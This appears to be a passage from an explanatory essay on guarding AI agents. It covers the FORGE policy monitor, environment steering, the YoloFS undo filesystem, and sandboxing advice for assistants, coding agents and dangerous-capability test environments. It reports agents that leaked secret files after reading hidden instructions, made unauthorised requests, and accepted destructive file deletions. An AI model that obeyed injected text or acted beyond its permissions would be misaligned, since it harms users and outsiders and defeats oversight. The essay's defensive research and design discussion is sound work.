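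*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which monitors an agent's tool calls from outside the model and records which messages and results could have influenced each action. If an email depends on a summary of a stranger's document, it also depends on the document. One of FORGE's rules blocks any email to an outsider that depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data.

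In a small trial, the researchers asked an agent to summarise an outside document that contained hidden instructions to leak secret files. With only a warning in its prompt, the agent leaked the files in all five attempts. With the FORGE monitor, it leaked nothing in five attempts under each of three sets of rules, and it still completed a harmless version of the task every time. Five attempts are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if the agent leaked files 45% of the time, it would have about a 5% chance of leaking nothing in five attempts (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The trial is better evidence that the monitor enforced its rules in this case than of how it would handle other attacks.

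In a second trial, a team of agents looked up drug information that they could use only with a supervisor agent's approval. Across 15 runs without FORGE, they made 40 unauthorised requests. With FORGE, none went through. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE.

In a larger test on AgentDojo, a collection of office, banking and travel tasks with 949 attacks, FORGE reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer one might find more ways to finish a task within the rules.

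*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) reports that limits can even improve an agent's work. Its system blocks an unsafe action, then tells the agent which rule the action broke and which data it may use instead. Across four collections of tests, the attack success rate fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%, and task success rose by up to 12.7%. However, the rules were specific to each task and could require, for example, that a shirt come from the customer's order history. Nora can't expect anyone to write such a rule each time she asks for something new.

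### YoloFS and undo

Another approach is to let the agent work and have the user decide later what to keep. YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built after collecting the 290 reports, holds every file change in a separate area until the user accepts it. After each command, it saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews all remaining changes together, and the agent can't accept them itself.

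The researchers tested this with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes because they seemed to fit the task. For example, it treated deleting a source folder as a normal part of publishing a program. YoloFS held the changes in all 11 tasks for review, so the user could still have rejected them.

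These projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file would be easy to spot. In a large project, one bad change might be hidden among hundreds of good ones, and a tired user could accept them all as quickly as they would approve a permission prompt. But the user would at least see a list of what had changed, instead of having to work out what a command would do.

Claude Code succeeded on 99% of 112 routine file tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it, and average interruptions fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task with YoloFS. Undo therefore seems to hinder ordinary file work very little. It would have suited the case of the 48,000 deleted files well, but YoloFS runs only on Linux and that developer used Windows.

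Undo works because the original files and the proposed changes are both on a disk that the user controls. When an agent sends data, the recipient gets a copy on another machine, which the user can't remove by restoring files. Flowsh therefore holds back file changes until a command has finished, but checks every network request before it leaves, even one that only reads a web page. YoloFS likewise asks before a program reads a sensitive file, because undo can't reverse an agent's reading of a password.

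Local undo also can't reverse actions on other people's systems, such as the deletion at PocketOS. Only the service that receives the request can make the action reversible, as Railway has since done with its 48-hour delay.

### Strict limits or more autonomy

The best argument for strict limits is that they block an action whatever its cause. A model that resists 99% of attacks may still fail to resist the next one, but it can't leak a file that its account can't open. Limits also protect people who never agreed to the risk, such as Nora's students.

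The argument for autonomy is that agents are valuable because nobody has to plan or supervise each step. Every blocked task goes back to a person, who may also make mistakes. Users also turn off protections that get in their way too often. Anthropic adds that the more capable agents become, the more people lose by not using them.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different actions. Limits should be strictest for actions that can't be reversed or that affect outsiders, such as sending data, publishing software or deleting something on a remote system. For changes to local files, reliable undo is usually better than repeated approval prompts. A tight sandbox can also give an agent more autonomy, as it did for Claude Code, where sandboxing reduced approval prompts by 84%.

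A personal assistant like Nora's is the hardest case because it handles both strangers' messages and private data. It should have its own account, prepared tools for common jobs and no general shell. It could email the six teachers freely, but if it has read text from outside the school, a message to anyone else should wait for Nora's approval. The request should show the recipient and the attachment, which she can judge without technical knowledge. Unusual jobs would be less convenient, and the agent could still send a teacher the wrong file.

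A coding agent needs a shell, so the protection has to come from limits on its environment. It should work in a sandbox that contains the project but no credentials for live systems, and it should be able to contact only the services the project needs. Waiting a day before installing new package versions would keep out much short-lived malware, although it would sometimes delay an urgent fix. File changes should be reversible, with a backup where the agent can't reach it. Within these limits the agent can run without constant approvals, but a person still needs to review the finished changes before anyone publishes them, because running code in a sandbox doesn't show whether it is any good.

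A test environment for dangerous capabilities should have the strictest outer boundary of all, because the agent may need complete freedom inside it. The machines should have no route to the internet and no real credentials, and the testers should test the boundary themselves before each run. Approval prompts would help little in runs that last more than a day, but a monitor outside the test network could stop a run automatically. A local copy of the usual tools and packages would meet most of the need that led AISI to open its connection, though the test would then reveal less about what an agent could do with full internet access.
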